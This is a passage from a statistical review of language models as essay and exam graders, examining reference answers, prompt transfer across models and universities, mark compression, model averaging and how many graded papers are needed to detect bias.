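| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by a person | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
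| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A wrong model answer was much worse than none, because it led the models to reject correct responses. An answer to a different question did no harm, presumably because it was clearly irrelevant. Verified answers from GPT-4o worked almost as well as human-written ones, so a teacher can probably let a language model draft the answer, provided someone checks it. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 model answers written by GPT-4 in a widely used test of AI systems and found that 15 were incorrect or had faulty reasoning.

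Language models do not always follow the reference answer, however. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and had 13 models grade responses against them. The models were supposed to accept any response that matched the supplied answer. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected responses that matched the supplied answer. With a plausible wrong answer, it fell only to 77.1%. When the replacement was the answer the model would have given anyway, accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any set of questions.

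The two studies seem to disagree about whether a wrong model answer misleads a language model partly because they define success in opposite ways. Lee and colleagues count a judgment as right if it follows the supplied answer, while Krumdick and colleagues count it as right if it agrees with the experts. A model that overrules a wrong answer therefore fails the first test and passes the second. The subject matter also differed, and models are more likely to overrule a wrong answer on well-known facts than on an accounting problem they find difficult.

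A model that relies on its own knowledge may catch a mistake in a teacher's answer key, but it may also ignore a definition that the course deliberately uses. A model that follows the key as closely as GPT-5 does will use the course's definition, but it will probably also apply any mistake in the key to every student's mark. Prompting does not reliably make a model follow the key. Stronger instructions to follow the supplied answer cut GPT-4o's loss on the randomly altered science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2.

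### One set of examples is one prompt

Adding a single example can change the marks. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* grew out of a case in which a model was scoring a financial-advice assistant, and adding one example of a 4-point answer to its prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In the paper's experiments, five models scored 4,781 machine-written responses from 1 to 5, first with no reference answer and then with one labelled as a 5. Between 35% and 49% of the marks changed. GPT-4o changed about 46% of its marks, compared with 16% to 25% on the same responses when the researchers reordered or relabelled the levels of the rubric.

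The reference answer added content as well as a mark, so this large effect isn't purely anchoring. Some of the changes may have been corrections. To isolate the effect of the mark, an experiment would have to keep the example's text the same and change only its mark.

Even a weak pull towards the examples' marks would make the model's marks unstable when a prompt has only one or two examples. Suppose a teacher picks two examples at random from essays whose marks have a standard deviation of 1.47, as Lundgren's did. The pair's average mark then has a standard deviation of about 1.04. If the model's marks move a fifth of the way towards that average, the choice of pair alone typically shifts the mean mark by about 0.21. With ten examples, the shift would be about 0.09. Differences in topic, length and style between the examples would add to this.

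So another choice of papers is another prompt, and sixty graded essays contain 1,770 possible pairs. A study that uses only one pair measures the effect of having examples and the peculiarities of that pair together. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the effect across possible sets of examples, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the change from paper to paper, and a study tries $k$ sets on the same $n$ test papers, the standard error of the average effect is approximately

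$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With $\tau = 0.21$ and $\sigma = 1$, testing one pair on sixty papers gives a standard error of 0.25 marks. Testing the same pair on 6,000 papers only reduces it to 0.21, because adding test papers doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of pair. Testing ten pairs on sixty papers gives a standard error of 0.15.

Zhao and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their examples differed from question to question, and the Texas collection alone has more than 80 questions. Their results therefore describe the effect of having five examples in general. Lundgren used the same two reference papers for all sixty essays, so we can't tell from his data whether reference papers in general fail to help or whether he happened to choose an unhelpful pair. The pilot's encouraging result has a similar weakness, since it depended on one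 reference paper that may have been unusually helpful.

Choosing similar examples for each paper removes the dependence on a single set of examples, but the model then grades every student with a different prompt. Two students with equally good answers may get different marks because the software retrieved a generously marked example for one and a harshly marked example for the other.

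## Does the best prompt for one model or university work for another?

Most of the experiments so far compared prompts on a single course, exam or public collection of essays. A department that copies the best-performing prompt assumes it will also suit its own students and markers, and perhaps a different model. Corsi and colleagues tested that assumption in October 2026 with undergraduate psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham.

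GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 assignments that staff had already marked as part of the students' degrees. According to OpRaise's May 2026 report, *AI in University Assessment*, the assignments covered 50 modules but came from only 125 volunteers. That averages about six papers per student. Papers by the same student tend to resemble each other, so these 761 provide less evidence than 761 papers by different students would.

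### Twenty-seven prompts per model

Every prompt told the model it was an experienced examiner at the university in question and asked for a mark from 0 to 100. Three other parts of the prompt each had three versions, and using every combination gave 27 prompts.

| Part | First version | Second version | Third version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | None | Condensed: one line per degree class, plus the names of the criteria | The university's full criteria |
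| Base rates | None | The share of papers in each degree class | The same, plus a debiasing instruction: a warning that models bunch their marks, and a request to use the full range |
| Scoring strategy | Give a mark directly | Judge each criterion, then combine the judgments | Choose a degree class, then a mark within it |

Each version of a part appears in nine prompts, with every combination of the other two parts, so this design can separate the effects of the parts, unlike Lundgren's "everything" prompt.

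The researchers set aside 153 papers as a calibration set: 27 from Cambridge, 92 from Manchester Metropolitan and 34 from Nottingham. Each model marked these papers under all 27 prompts. For each model, the researchers picked the prompt with the lowest RMSE across the three universities combined, then measured the results using that prompt's marks on the other 608 papers, the test set. They split the papers at random within each university rather than by student, so many students probably had work in both sets.

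The test of scoring strategies is weakened by its prompts, which told the models to do the step-by-step evaluation internally and leave it out of the answer. This kept the outputs comparable, but a model that cannot write down its reasoning has little chance to reason step by step unless it has a separate hidden stage for it.

### What each part did

The table shows each version's RMSE on the calibration papers, averaged over the nine prompts that contained it. The averages are calculated from the researchers' published results for each prompt.

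| Version | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No criteria | 10.97 | 9.36 | 9.14 |
| Condensed criteria | 11.02 | 9.50 | 9.03 |
| Full criteria | 10.89 | 10.89 | 9.10 |
| No base rates | 11.17 | 10.17 | 9.16 |
| Base rates | 10.77 | 9.56 | 9.03 |
| Base rates and debiasing | 10.95 | 10.02 | 9.07 |
| Mark directly | 10.94 | 10.20 | 9.24 |
| Criterion by criterion | 11.19 | 9.63 | 8.96 |
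| Degree class first | 10.76 | 9.91 | 9.07 |

The choice of prompt affected Gemini most. Its RMSE ranged from 8.6 with its best prompt to 11.9 with its worst, a difference of 3.3 points. The difference was 1.2 points for Claude (10.5 to 11.7) and 0.7 for GPT (8.8 to 9.5).

Giving the models the full criteria, rather than none, raised Gemini's average absolute error by 1.26 marks and made no detectable difference to Claude's or GPT's. Gemini's RMSE rose by 2.4 points when it gave a mark directly, 1.3 when it marked criterion by criterion and 0.9 when it chose a degree class first. Corsi and colleagues do not report whether the full criteria made Gemini harsher, more lenient or worse at ranking the papers.

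Base rates lowered the average absolute error by 0.46 marks for Claude and 0.48 for Gemini. They did not improve GPT's accuracy, and they lowered its marks, which were already too low, by 0.90. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers calculated the base rates from the same calibration papers they used to measure the effect.

The debiasing instruction did not improve any model's marking. It raised Claude's average error by 0.21 marks and lowered both Claude's and GPT's marks a little further, even though a request to use the full range should produce more high marks as well as more low ones.

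GPT's best prompt nevertheless included the debiasing instruction. The margin was small, with an RMSE of 8.76 against 8.86 for the same prompt without base rates or debiasing. The other two best prompts included base rates but no criteria section, although Gemini's did list the names of the criteria.

### Using one model's best prompt for another

Each model had a different best prompt. The published figures also show what it would have cost to give one model another's prompt:

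| Prompt chosen for | RMSE of Claude | RMSE of Gemini | RMSE of GPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 10.45 | 9.28 | 8.78 |
| Gemini | 10.89 | 8.58 | 8.93 |
| GPT | 11.50 | 9.43 | 8.76 |

The best prompt for Claude worked practically as well for GPT as GPT's own best prompt, but GPT's best prompt was the second worst of the 27 for Claude. These results come from the same calibration papers used to pick each model's best prompt, so using the other model's prompt probably does slightly less harm than they suggest.

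### Do prompt rankings carry over between universities?

Corsi and colleagues also ranked the 27 prompts separately at each university and calculated the Spearman correlations between the rankings.

| Universities compared | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan | 0.15 | −0.14 | −0.61 |
| Cambridge and Nottingham | 0.41 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham | −0.12 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

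The median of the nine correlations is about zero, so knowing a prompt's rank at one university did almost nothing to predict its rank at another. Each university may need its own prompt, or the rankings may be mostly noise. Noise is very plausible for GPT, because its prompts performed almost equally well overall and a few unusual papers could reorder them. Even a correlation of −0.61 is therefore weak evidence that prompts that work well at Cambridge work badly at Manchester.

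Gemini gives better evidence of a real difference between universities, because its results varied much more from prompt to prompt. Its best prompt at Cambridge included the full criteria, although these worsened its results overall. The best prompt on the pooled papers ranked only 18th at Cambridge. But Cambridge had only 27 calibration papers. The full criteria also differ between universities, so Cambridge's may have been clearer.

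Some of the disagreement may also come from how generous each prompt makes the model. Cambridge's marks averaged 68 and the other two universities' about 62.5, so a prompt that makes a model more generous could do well at Cambridge and badly elsewhere without changing the order of the papers. Ranking the prompts again after removing each one's bias would show how much.

### The earlier poster

In June 2026, four months before the paper, the team made a stronger claim in a conference poster, *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues). The poster reports a best and a worst condition for each university, using only the calibration papers. It does not name the universities, but readers can identify them from its figures.

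| University | Lowest RMSE | Highest RMSE | RMSE if every paper gets the average mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| Nottingham | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

The researchers concluded that a bad prompt destroys information that even the average mark would preserve. However, the best and worst conditions at each university used different models as well as different prompts. At Cambridge, Claude's RMSE fell from 10.94 to 8.17 with its best prompt, and switching to Gemini accounted for the remaining 2.3 points of the gap between the worst and best conditions.

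According to the poster, the gaps are upper bounds because the researchers used the same papers to pick the extremes and to measure them. They left a check on unseen papers to future work. The October paper has a test set, but it was used only with one pooled prompt per model, not with the prompts that had done best at each university. It is therefore still unknown whether choosing a prompt for each university works better than using one prompt for all of them.

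The best prompt for a university may depend on just a few papers. At Manchester Metropolitan, the poster's best condition was GPT with the full criteria, no base rates and the degree class first. In the October paper, it was GPT with no criteria, no base rates and a criterion-by-criterion strategy. Judging by its percentages, the poster seems to have used all 92 of the university's calibration papers, while the October analysis used the 87 that had a mark from every model under every prompt. If nothing else changed, dropping five papers switched the recommendation from full criteria to no criteria.

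The poster also reported that scoring strategy explained 35% of the variation between GPT's prompts, but that variation was very small. When the researchers later analysed the errors on individual papers, no part of the prompt had a reliable effect on GPT.

### Results on the 608 test papers

The next table shows the best figure in each column among the three models and four ways of combining their marks, so figures in the same row can come from different methods. "Spread" means standard deviation. The sixth column, calculated from the published figures, shows the lowest RMSE that would remain after exactly removing a method's average harshness.

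| University | Papers | Best QWK | Spread of human marks | Best RMSE | Best RMSE without bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.345 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.3 |

Giving every paper its university's average mark would produce an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the human marks. Compared with this baseline, reading the papers reduced the RMSE by about 19% at Cambridge, 6% at Manchester Metropolitan and 4% at Nottingham. Claude and GPT each had an RMSE of 7.6 at Nottingham, which was worse than the baseline. On the calibration papers, the baseline RMSE would have been about 9.9, judging by the poster's figures, and Claude did worse than that under all 27 prompts.

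The marks still correlated with the human marks, with a best Spearman correlation of 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan and 0.48 at Nottingham. The Cambridge figure is well within the range of correlations between human markers of psychology, while the other two are near or below the bottom of that range.

The best model also differed between universities. GPT had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge (0.609) but the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan (0.282), where Claude had the highest. At Nottingham, Claude ranked the papers best, but Gemini had the smallest errors. Some of these differences may be due to chance, especially at Nottingham, where they are small.

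The models did much better at Cambridge. In May, the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reported that the researchers suspected the reason was the range of grades, which it described as narrowest at Cambridge. The October figures do not support this explanation. Nottingham's marks have the narrowest spread, and Manchester Metropolitan's have the widest, which should raise its QWK if anything.

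Corsi and colleagues tested the idea by calculating how much smaller the gap would be if the two universities had the same mix of degree classes. Combining the three models gave an MAE of 5.2 at Cambridge and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. Equalising the mix would remove only 0.4 of that 3.1-mark gap. The rest comes from larger errors at Manchester Metropolitan on papers in the same class. Among papers that staff marked in the 60s, the MAE was 2.4 at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Metropolitan.

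The study can't show what caused that difference, because the type of work varied with the university. All the Cambridge papers were examination essays, while the Manchester Metropolitan papers were coursework, including research reports, case studies and reflective pieces. Staff at Manchester Metropolitan may also have marked less consistently, which would make their marks harder for anyone to match, but this can't be checked because each paper had only one mark.

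### How much of the compression is real?

All three models, however, compressed the marks at all three universities. The spread of the machine marks was between 46% and 83% of the human spread. Every model over-marked weak papers and under-marked strong ones at every university.

| Human mark | Average machine mark minus human mark |
| --- | --- |
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
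| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

Put another way, when staff had marked two papers 10 marks apart, the models on average put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart. This makes the compression sound worse than it is. The figure is the slope of the line that predicts machine marks from human ones, which is

$$\text{slope} = r\,\frac{s_m}{s_h}$$

where $r$ is the correlation and $s_m$ and $s_h$ are the spreads of the machine and human marks. Even with no compression at all, a correlation of 0.5 would shrink a 10-mark difference to 5. For Claude, whose rank correlation over all the test papers was 0.485, about 5 of the 10 marks disappear because it disagrees with the human markers about which papers are better, and only about 2 because its marks are less spread out.

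The same caution applies to the errors of more than 11 marks at the two ends of the mark range. Some papers get a very high human mark because they are excellent, and others because the marker was generous that day. An accurate second marker would give the generously marked papers a lower mark, which would look like under-marking.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, avoided this problem. Twelve models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 American school essays in four sets. Each American essay had marks from two independent markers, so Sunkavalli could sort the essays by the first marker's mark and compare the models' marks with the second marker's. Compression clearly remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other, so it is a real fault in some settings but not in all. Corsi and colleagues had only one human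 mark per paper and could not run this check, although the narrower spread of their models' marks does not depend on how the papers are sorted.

### Why stretching the marks did not help

If machine marks are too low and too close together, an obvious remedy is to add a constant and spread them out. Corsi and colleagues estimated both corrections on the calibration papers and applied them to the test papers.

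Adding a constant to a model's marks worked fairly well. For Claude, adding 3.9 points lowered the MAE from 7.39 to 6.71 and raised the QWK from 0.393 to 0.459. Gemini already had little bias and did not reliably improve. One constant cannot suit every kind of work, though. At Manchester Metropolitan, the combined models under-marked research reports by an average of 6.0 marks and coursework essays by only 1.4.

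Stretching the marks until their spread matched the human one raised Claude's QWK further, to 0.491, but its MAE rose to 7.58, worse than with no correction at all. The formulas used for Lundgren's essays explain why. When the bias is zero and the two spreads are equal, they reduce to

$$\text{RMSE} = s_h\sqrt{2(1-r)} \qquad \text{QWK} = r$$

After stretching, the RMSE at a correlation of 0.5 is exactly $s_h$, the same as giving every paper the average mark. At lower correlations it is worse. Stretching enlarges the errors as well as the real differences between papers. Only at Cambridge was the correlation above 0.5.

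As with Lundgren's essays, squared error is smallest when the spread of the machine marks is only $r\,s_h$, the correlation times the human spread, which leaves an RMSE of $s_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, the combined models' marks had roughly 52% and 70% of the human spread, with rank correlations of only 0.39 and 0.48, so the most accurate linear correction would have narrowed the spread further. At Cambridge, that correction would have widened the spread, but by much less than the researchers did.

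Sunkavalli's Brazilian results fit these formulas closely. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and the models' average correlation with them was 0.515. Rescaling the models' marks to match the human standard deviation should therefore give an RMSE of about 177, and fitting the best straight line should give about 154. Sunkavalli reports 178 for a method that matches the whole distribution of marks and 154 for a linear one. Sunkavalli attributes the first result to overfitting, but the formula predicts an error of that size even with no overfitting.

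A department therefore has to choose between marks that look realistic and marks with small errors. A linear correction cannot provide both, because it leaves the papers in the same order.

### Why averaging the models did not help

Averaging several markers cancels errors only if they make different ones. If $k$ models have errors of the same size with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, averaging their marks multiplies the typical error by

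$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

Averaging the marks of three models with independent errors would cut the RMSE by 42%. In this study, the errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, so the expected reduction is about 3%. The results over all the test papers were consistent with this. The individual models had RMSEs of 9.5 to 9.6, and their averaged marks had an RMSE of 9.3.

Corsi and colleagues also tried the median, an average weighted by each model's accuracy, and a method based on the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible mark. The weighted average did not differ significantly from the best single model at any university. But a department that averages the models does not have to guess which one will suit it.

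The correlations are high partly because all three models' errors are measured against the same human mark. Holding the human mark constant lowered the correlations to between 0.74 and 0.78. All three models' marks also differed from the human mark in the same direction on 63% of papers, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

Corsi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models share their mistakes. That is probably right, but errors by the human markers could also explain it. If a human marker misjudges a paper, three perfect graders will all disagree with the human in the same way. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with staff least, and either shared model errors or inconsistent human marking could produce that pattern. The models do seem to make some of the errors, since all three gave higher marks for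 complex sentences and the human markers did not.

Research on models that judge other models' output also finds shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, and that no way of weighting them could raise this to three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors, so using better models may not make a panel more useful.

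The models' confidence ratings did not help identify their marking mistakes either. Corsi and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with every mark, and each model gave nearly the same rating every time. Claude's rating was 62 out of 100 in 56% of cases. For Gemini and GPT, higher confidence was associated with slightly larger errors.

### Other exams and newer versions

The calibration sets at individual universities were too small to settle whether rankings carry over, but Habibullah and colleagues had far more papers. They ran 17 open-weight models with a neutral prompt on their two programming exams, both from the same Saudi university. The models' errors on the two exams were essentially uncorrelated (Spearman correlation of −0.07). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the largest error on the computer vision exam and statistically tied for the smallest on the machine learning exam. Chance is an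 unlikely explanation with samples this large, so a model's rank can change even between two courses at one university.

Training on marked papers carried over better. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small models, adjusting their parameters using papers with human marks. Training on the machine learning exam lowered the average MAE on the computer vision exam from 5.54 to 3.57, even though the training included no marked papers from the computer vision exam. Training on the computer vision exam itself lowered it to 1.90. The models evidently learned something general about grading, as well as much that was specific to each exam.

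A model's harshness can also change from one set of essays to another. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient of the twelve models on the Brazilian essays, marking 30 points above the human reference. On the American essays, it marked below the humans by an average of 19% of the scale, and six of the other ten models were less harsh. The direction of the bias also varies between studies. The three models in the psychology study marked too low on average, whereas Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported the opposite in August.

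A prompt chosen to suit one version of a model can give different marks with the next. When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 with the same prompt and essays, the marks fell by 133 points out of 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted the marks by at least 19 points. A department that keeps its prompt may therefore still see its marks change when its provider updates the model.

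### Limits of the psychology study

The study covers one discipline in one country and has only one moderated mark per paper. It tested one fixed wording for each level of each part of the prompt, so a better-written debiasing instruction might have worked. The result for "full criteria" applies only to the three documents that these universities used. The study did not use Google's largest model because the larger versions could not reliably handle the volume of requests.

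No replication or published reply seems to have appeared yet. The researchers released the marks and code, so others can repeat the calculations, but they cannot try a new prompt or model on the same assignments because the students did not consent to publishing them. The closest comparison from another discipline is the bioscience study by Kay and colleagues, which also found compression under every prompt.

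The most important omission may be graded examples, which Corsi and colleagues left out on purpose. *MADRAG* (2026) tested them where compression does the most harm, on American school essays to which at least one human marker had given the lowest or highest possible score for some trait. Supplying similar essays with their human scores did the most to bring the model's scores closer to the human ones. Having several models debate the score without examples helped much less. The compression in the psychology study persisted despite base rates and an explicit warning, but it might not persist if the model were given a few marked papers from the same course.

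## What can three, ten or sixty graded papers establish?

Every figure from these experiments would have been somewhat different with another sample of papers from the same course. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. A figure's 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of it. If the papers are a random sample and the formula suits the data, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value.

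For the bias, the standard error depends on $s_d$, the standard deviation of machine mark minus human mark:

$$\text{SE}(\text{bias}) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \qquad s_d^2 = s_h^2 + s_m^2 - 2\,r\,s_h s_m$$

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so its interval is lopsided. The usual method, Fisher's z, stretches the scale first, calculates the interval there, and converts the two ends back:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad \text{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

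For kappa, a common approximation is

$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-P_e}\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{n}}$$

In small samples $s_d$ is uncertain, so the interval for the bias has to extend more than two standard errors each way. It extends 4.30 standard errors each way for three papers, 2.26 for ten and 2.00 for sixty. The table shows the results of these formulas for a grader like GPT-4 under Lundgren's basic prompt, for which $s_d$ is about 1.41 marks.

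| | 3 papers | 10 papers | 60 papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin of error on the bias, in marks | ±3.5 | ±1.0 | ±0.37 |
| Interval around a correlation of 0.30 | none | −0.41 to 0.78 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Interval around a kappa of 0.18 | formula unusable | −0.19 to 0.55 | 0.03 to 0.33 |
| Chance that a random order matches the human one | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3.6 million | practically zero |

With three papers, $n-3$ is zero, so the formula gives no confidence interval for the correlation. Matching the human order is also weak evidence, because a random order of three papers would match it one time in six. In Lundgren's pilot, one of the four prompts matched the human order, but if all four had produced independent random orders, there would have been a 52% chance of at least one match.

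The pilot's most encouraging result was that GPT-4's average absolute error fell by 0.83 marks when it was given a reference paper. The improvements on the three papers were 0.5, 2 and 0 marks, which gives an interval from −1.8 to 3.4 for the average improvement. So the data are also compatible with a reference paper making the marks much less accurate.

Ten papers are enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but not to estimate agreement precisely. An observed correlation has to reach about 0.63 before its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and an observed correlation of 0.80 could reflect a true value anywhere from 0.34 to 0.95.

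### Lundgren's sixty essays again

These intervals follow from the figures that Lundgren published:

| Prompt | Bias | Pearson correlation | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 0.28 to 1.02 | 0.05 to 0.51 | 0.03 to 0.33 |
| Criteria | −0.28 to 0.44 | 0.06 to 0.52 | 0.04 to 0.28 |
| References | 0.01 to 0.69 | 0.20 to 0.62 | −0.06 to 0.22 |
| Everything | −0.16 to 0.60 | 0.01 to 0.48 | 0.00 to 0.26 |

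Sixty essays are enough to rule out strong agreement between GPT-4 and the teachers. No kappa interval goes above 0.33, far below the 0.61 needed for "substantial" agreement, and no correlation interval goes above 0.62. But sixty essays can't show that GPT-4 agreed with the teachers less than another teacher would have, because all four correlation intervals include 0.47, the bottom of the range for pairs of human markers in compulsory psychology units.

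They also cannot rank the prompts. The basic prompt matched the teachers on 21 essays, and the next best prompts each matched them on 16. Since GPT-4 marked the same essays with each prompt, the comparison depends only on essays where one prompt matched the teachers and the other did not. The evidence for the basic prompt would be strongest if there were exactly five such essays and it matched the teachers on all of them. But five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way once in 16 attempts, or about 6% of the time, so even this result would miss the usual 5% threshold. Any other split consistent with 21 and 16 is weaker evidence.

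The gap between correlations of 0.43 and 0.30 is not decisive either. Testing it requires the correlation between GPT-4's marks under the two prompts, which Lundgren does not report. If that correlation were 0.6, the gap would be about 1.2 standard errors.

### Choosing the best prompt on the same papers

If a department tries several equally good prompts, their results will still differ by chance, and the best result will tend to overstate how good its prompt is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With independent, normally distributed errors, the overstatement averages 1.03 standard errors for the best of four prompts, 1.42 for the best of eight, and 2.00 for the best of 27, the number Corsi and colleagues tried.

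The grades from Lundgren's four prompts matched the teachers' grades on an average of 17 essays, with a standard error of about 3.5 for each prompt. If all four prompts were equally good and their errors independent, we would expect the highest score to be about 3.6 above the average by chance. The basic prompt had the highest score, 4 above the average.

In practice the errors are not independent, because every prompt faces the same papers. A batch that is unusually hard to mark will make all the prompts look bad together, without helping any of them to win. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate this shared error from the error specific to each prompt. In their model, the winner's average overstatement is

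$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}} \qquad e = \text{SE}\times\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the multiplier for $K$ prompts (1.03, 1.42 and so on, not Cohen's kappa), $\rho$ is the correlation between the prompts' errors, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the real differences between the prompts. For 27 equally good prompts, a correlation of 0.75 halves the overstatement to one standard error, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.63 standard errors. Real differences reduce it further, because the top-scoring prompt then scores highest partly because it is better.

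This gives a rough check on the psychology study. An RMSE of about 9, measured on 150 papers, has a standard error of about 0.5 if the errors are normally distributed. If the errors of GPT's 27 prompts correlated at 0.9, the best and worst of 27 equally good prompts would differ by about 0.7 points by chance, which matches GPT's range. The 0.9 is a guess, since the researchers don't report the correlation. Gemini's range of 3.3 points is too wide to be chance, because even independent errors would produce a range of only about 2.3.

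The remedy is to test the chosen prompt on papers that were not used to choose it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the model cannot memorise the calibration papers, as a model trained on them could, because its parameters stay fixed. Separate test papers are still needed because the choice of prompt depends on the peculiarities of the calibration papers. The remedy stops working once anyone uses the test papers to choose between prompts.

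Corsi and colleagues chose prompts by RMSE instead of QWK because RMSE is more stable in small samples, and they pooled the universities because the best prompt for each one was unstable. On their 608 test papers, all three models had an RMSE of 9.5 to 9.6. For Gemini and GPT, that was worse than the 8.6 and 8.8 their chosen prompts had on the calibration papers, as expected from the winner's curse. But Claude's RMSE improved from 10.5, so chance differences between the two sets of papers also mattered.

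The luck of the split can matter considerably. All five Cambridge papers with third-class marks ended up in the test set, so the 27 calibration papers could not show how the model would mark weak Cambridge work with any prompt. A random split would put all five in the test set almost a third of the time.

Hu and Tang measured the curse in a harsher setting, where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions or solving maths problems and kept any version that scored better. When the same 16 test questions were reused throughout, the final score overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points when 256 questions were used. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a precise estimate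 needs a larger set of unused questions.

A small sample can also make the wrong prompt look best. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, had a small model sort 120 customer-support tickets using eight prompts, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets at random. In 43% of draws, the prompt that looked best on the 20 tickets was not the best on all 120. With 80 tickets, a cautious statistical comparison could rule out the worst prompt 97% of the time, but could rule out only about two of the other seven.

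A department may therefore care more about how it chooses a prompt than about which prompt wins. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish which prompt scored best on one sample from how well prompts chosen this way will do on new data. They estimate the second by repeatedly splitting a set of fresh items, weighting the candidate prompts by their scores on one part and measuring the result on the other.

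### How many essays does it take to notice a bias?

Kucia and colleagues asked how many essays it takes to detect that a model is too harsh or too lenient. They used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing thousands of new samples from the data, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. They started with a sample size of 5, increased it by 5 at a time, and stopped as soon as the interval for the bias excluded zero.

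The researchers did this for 200 combinations of model, trait, prompt and part of a dataset. For the six traits of ELLIPSE, the median number of essays needed was 5 and the maximum was 85. For ASAP 2.0, the median was 10 and the maximum was 1,460. In two of the 60 DREsS combinations, the interval never excluded zero. They conclude that small sets of marked essays are often enough to find and correct a model's harshness.

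If each step only added five more marked essays, the method would have two serious faults. The first is that it would test for bias repeatedly and stop once a test found any. Even if the intervals had exactly their stated coverage, an unbiased grader would be wrongly flagged as biased at least once about 19% of the time in ten tests, and about 32% of the time in fifty.

The other fault is that the bootstrap is unreliable with five essays. Suppose a model marks three essays one mark too low and two exactly right. Only about 1% of resamples will consist entirely of the two correct marks, so the interval will exclude zero and the method will report a bias. An unbiased grader with normally distributed errors would fail this first test about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

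*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes this kind of bootstrap interval as inaccurate in small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) found that with fewer than 50 cases and a true success rate of 80% or more, its coverage was erratic and often below 95%. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and his software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15.

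However, the researchers' description doesn't make clear which essays went into each sample, and their results suggest that they drew every resample from the whole collection. In that case the interval would exclude zero once the sample size passed

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\,s_d}{\text{bias}}\right)^2$$

The table compares this formula with the published results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column gives the figures for the original test and training parts of each dataset.

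| Mark and prompt | Bias | $s_d$ | $N$ from the formula | $N$ reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELLIPSE grammar, short | −1.04 | 0.63 | 2 | 5 and 5 |
| ASAP 2.0 overall, short | −0.39 | 0.80 | 17 | 20 and 20 |
| ELLIPSE cohesion, short | −0.12 | 0.57 | 86 | 70 and 85 |
| DREsS content, short | +0.18 | 0.94 | 105 | 95 and 100 |
| DREsS organization, short | −0.24 | 0.92 | 57 | 525 and 25 |
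| ASAP 2.0 overall, full criteria | −0.05 | 0.85 | about 1,100 | 515 and 1,460 |
| DREsS content, full criteria | +0.02 | 0.94 | about 8,500 | 340 and not reached |
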